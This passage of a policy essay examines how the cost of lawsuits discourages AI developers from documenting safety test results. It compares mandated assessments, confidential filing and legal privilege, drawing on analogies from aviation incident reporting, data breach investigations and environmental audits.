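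0.10 × $5,000,000 − $200,000 = $300,000

If the company must put any fault in writing, and expects each written finding to cost it $4 million in lawsuits and penalties, the sum becomes

0.10 × ($5,000,000 − $4,000,000) − $200,000 = −$100,000

The company is now better off not running the test. It could also run the test and discuss the result only by phone, but then there would be no record when the next team made the same mistake.

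The figures are invented, but something similar happens after data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all, because the other side in a lawsuit might obtain it. The company's own security staff could then miss advice they needed to prevent another breach.

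#### Minimum duties

A law can name the assessments every developer must carry out, so that skipping one is a violation. Europe's code of practice does some of this by requiring its signatories to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In the example, the company would have to run the test even at a loss.

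A minimum duty doesn't make anyone write candidly, and a company that resents the test can choose an easy version of it. Lists of required tests also go out of date, and if lawmakers add new tests without removing old ones, they will produce the kind of clutter that Rae and Provan describe. Canada's scored questionnaire avoids some of this by rewarding safeguards, but it requires many yes-or-no answers.

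#### Confidential filing

Confidential filing could instead reduce the $4 million cost. If it cut that cost to $1 million, the expected benefit of the test would rise to $200,000, and the company would again want to run it.

Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. People have filed well over a million reports. This system would be harder to copy for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that officials could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. California keeps AI incident reports out of its public records, but this doesn't protect companies from penalties, because the attorney general can still sue over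 what they did.

#### Legal privilege

Companies can already protect some assessments by having lawyers commission them, since American courts generally shield confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but this protection is uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach, even though a law firm had overseen the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

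Privilege is the worst of these answers if the purpose of writing is to improve decisions. A company has to limit who sees a document to keep it privileged, which may exclude the engineers who could fix the problem. An employee who saw a dangerous finding would then have to decide whether to become a whistleblower. A legislature could create a privilege that allowed wider sharing inside the company, as some American states have done for environmental audits, but accident victims might then be unable to prove what managers knew.

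The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for violations, report them promptly and fix them. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies reported under this policy were mostly minor compared with those inspectors found. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have chosen not to disclose them. If AI developers received lower penalties for reporting their own failures, it would be similarly unclear whether those reporting only minor failures had left out serious ones.

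Requiring developers to run a set list of assessments and file the full results confidentially looks more promising than either measure alone. Developers could not skip a listed test, and they would have less reason to report its results vaguely. Officials would have to read the filings and question the people who wrote them, as Stanford's panel did, which would cost far more than storing the filings.
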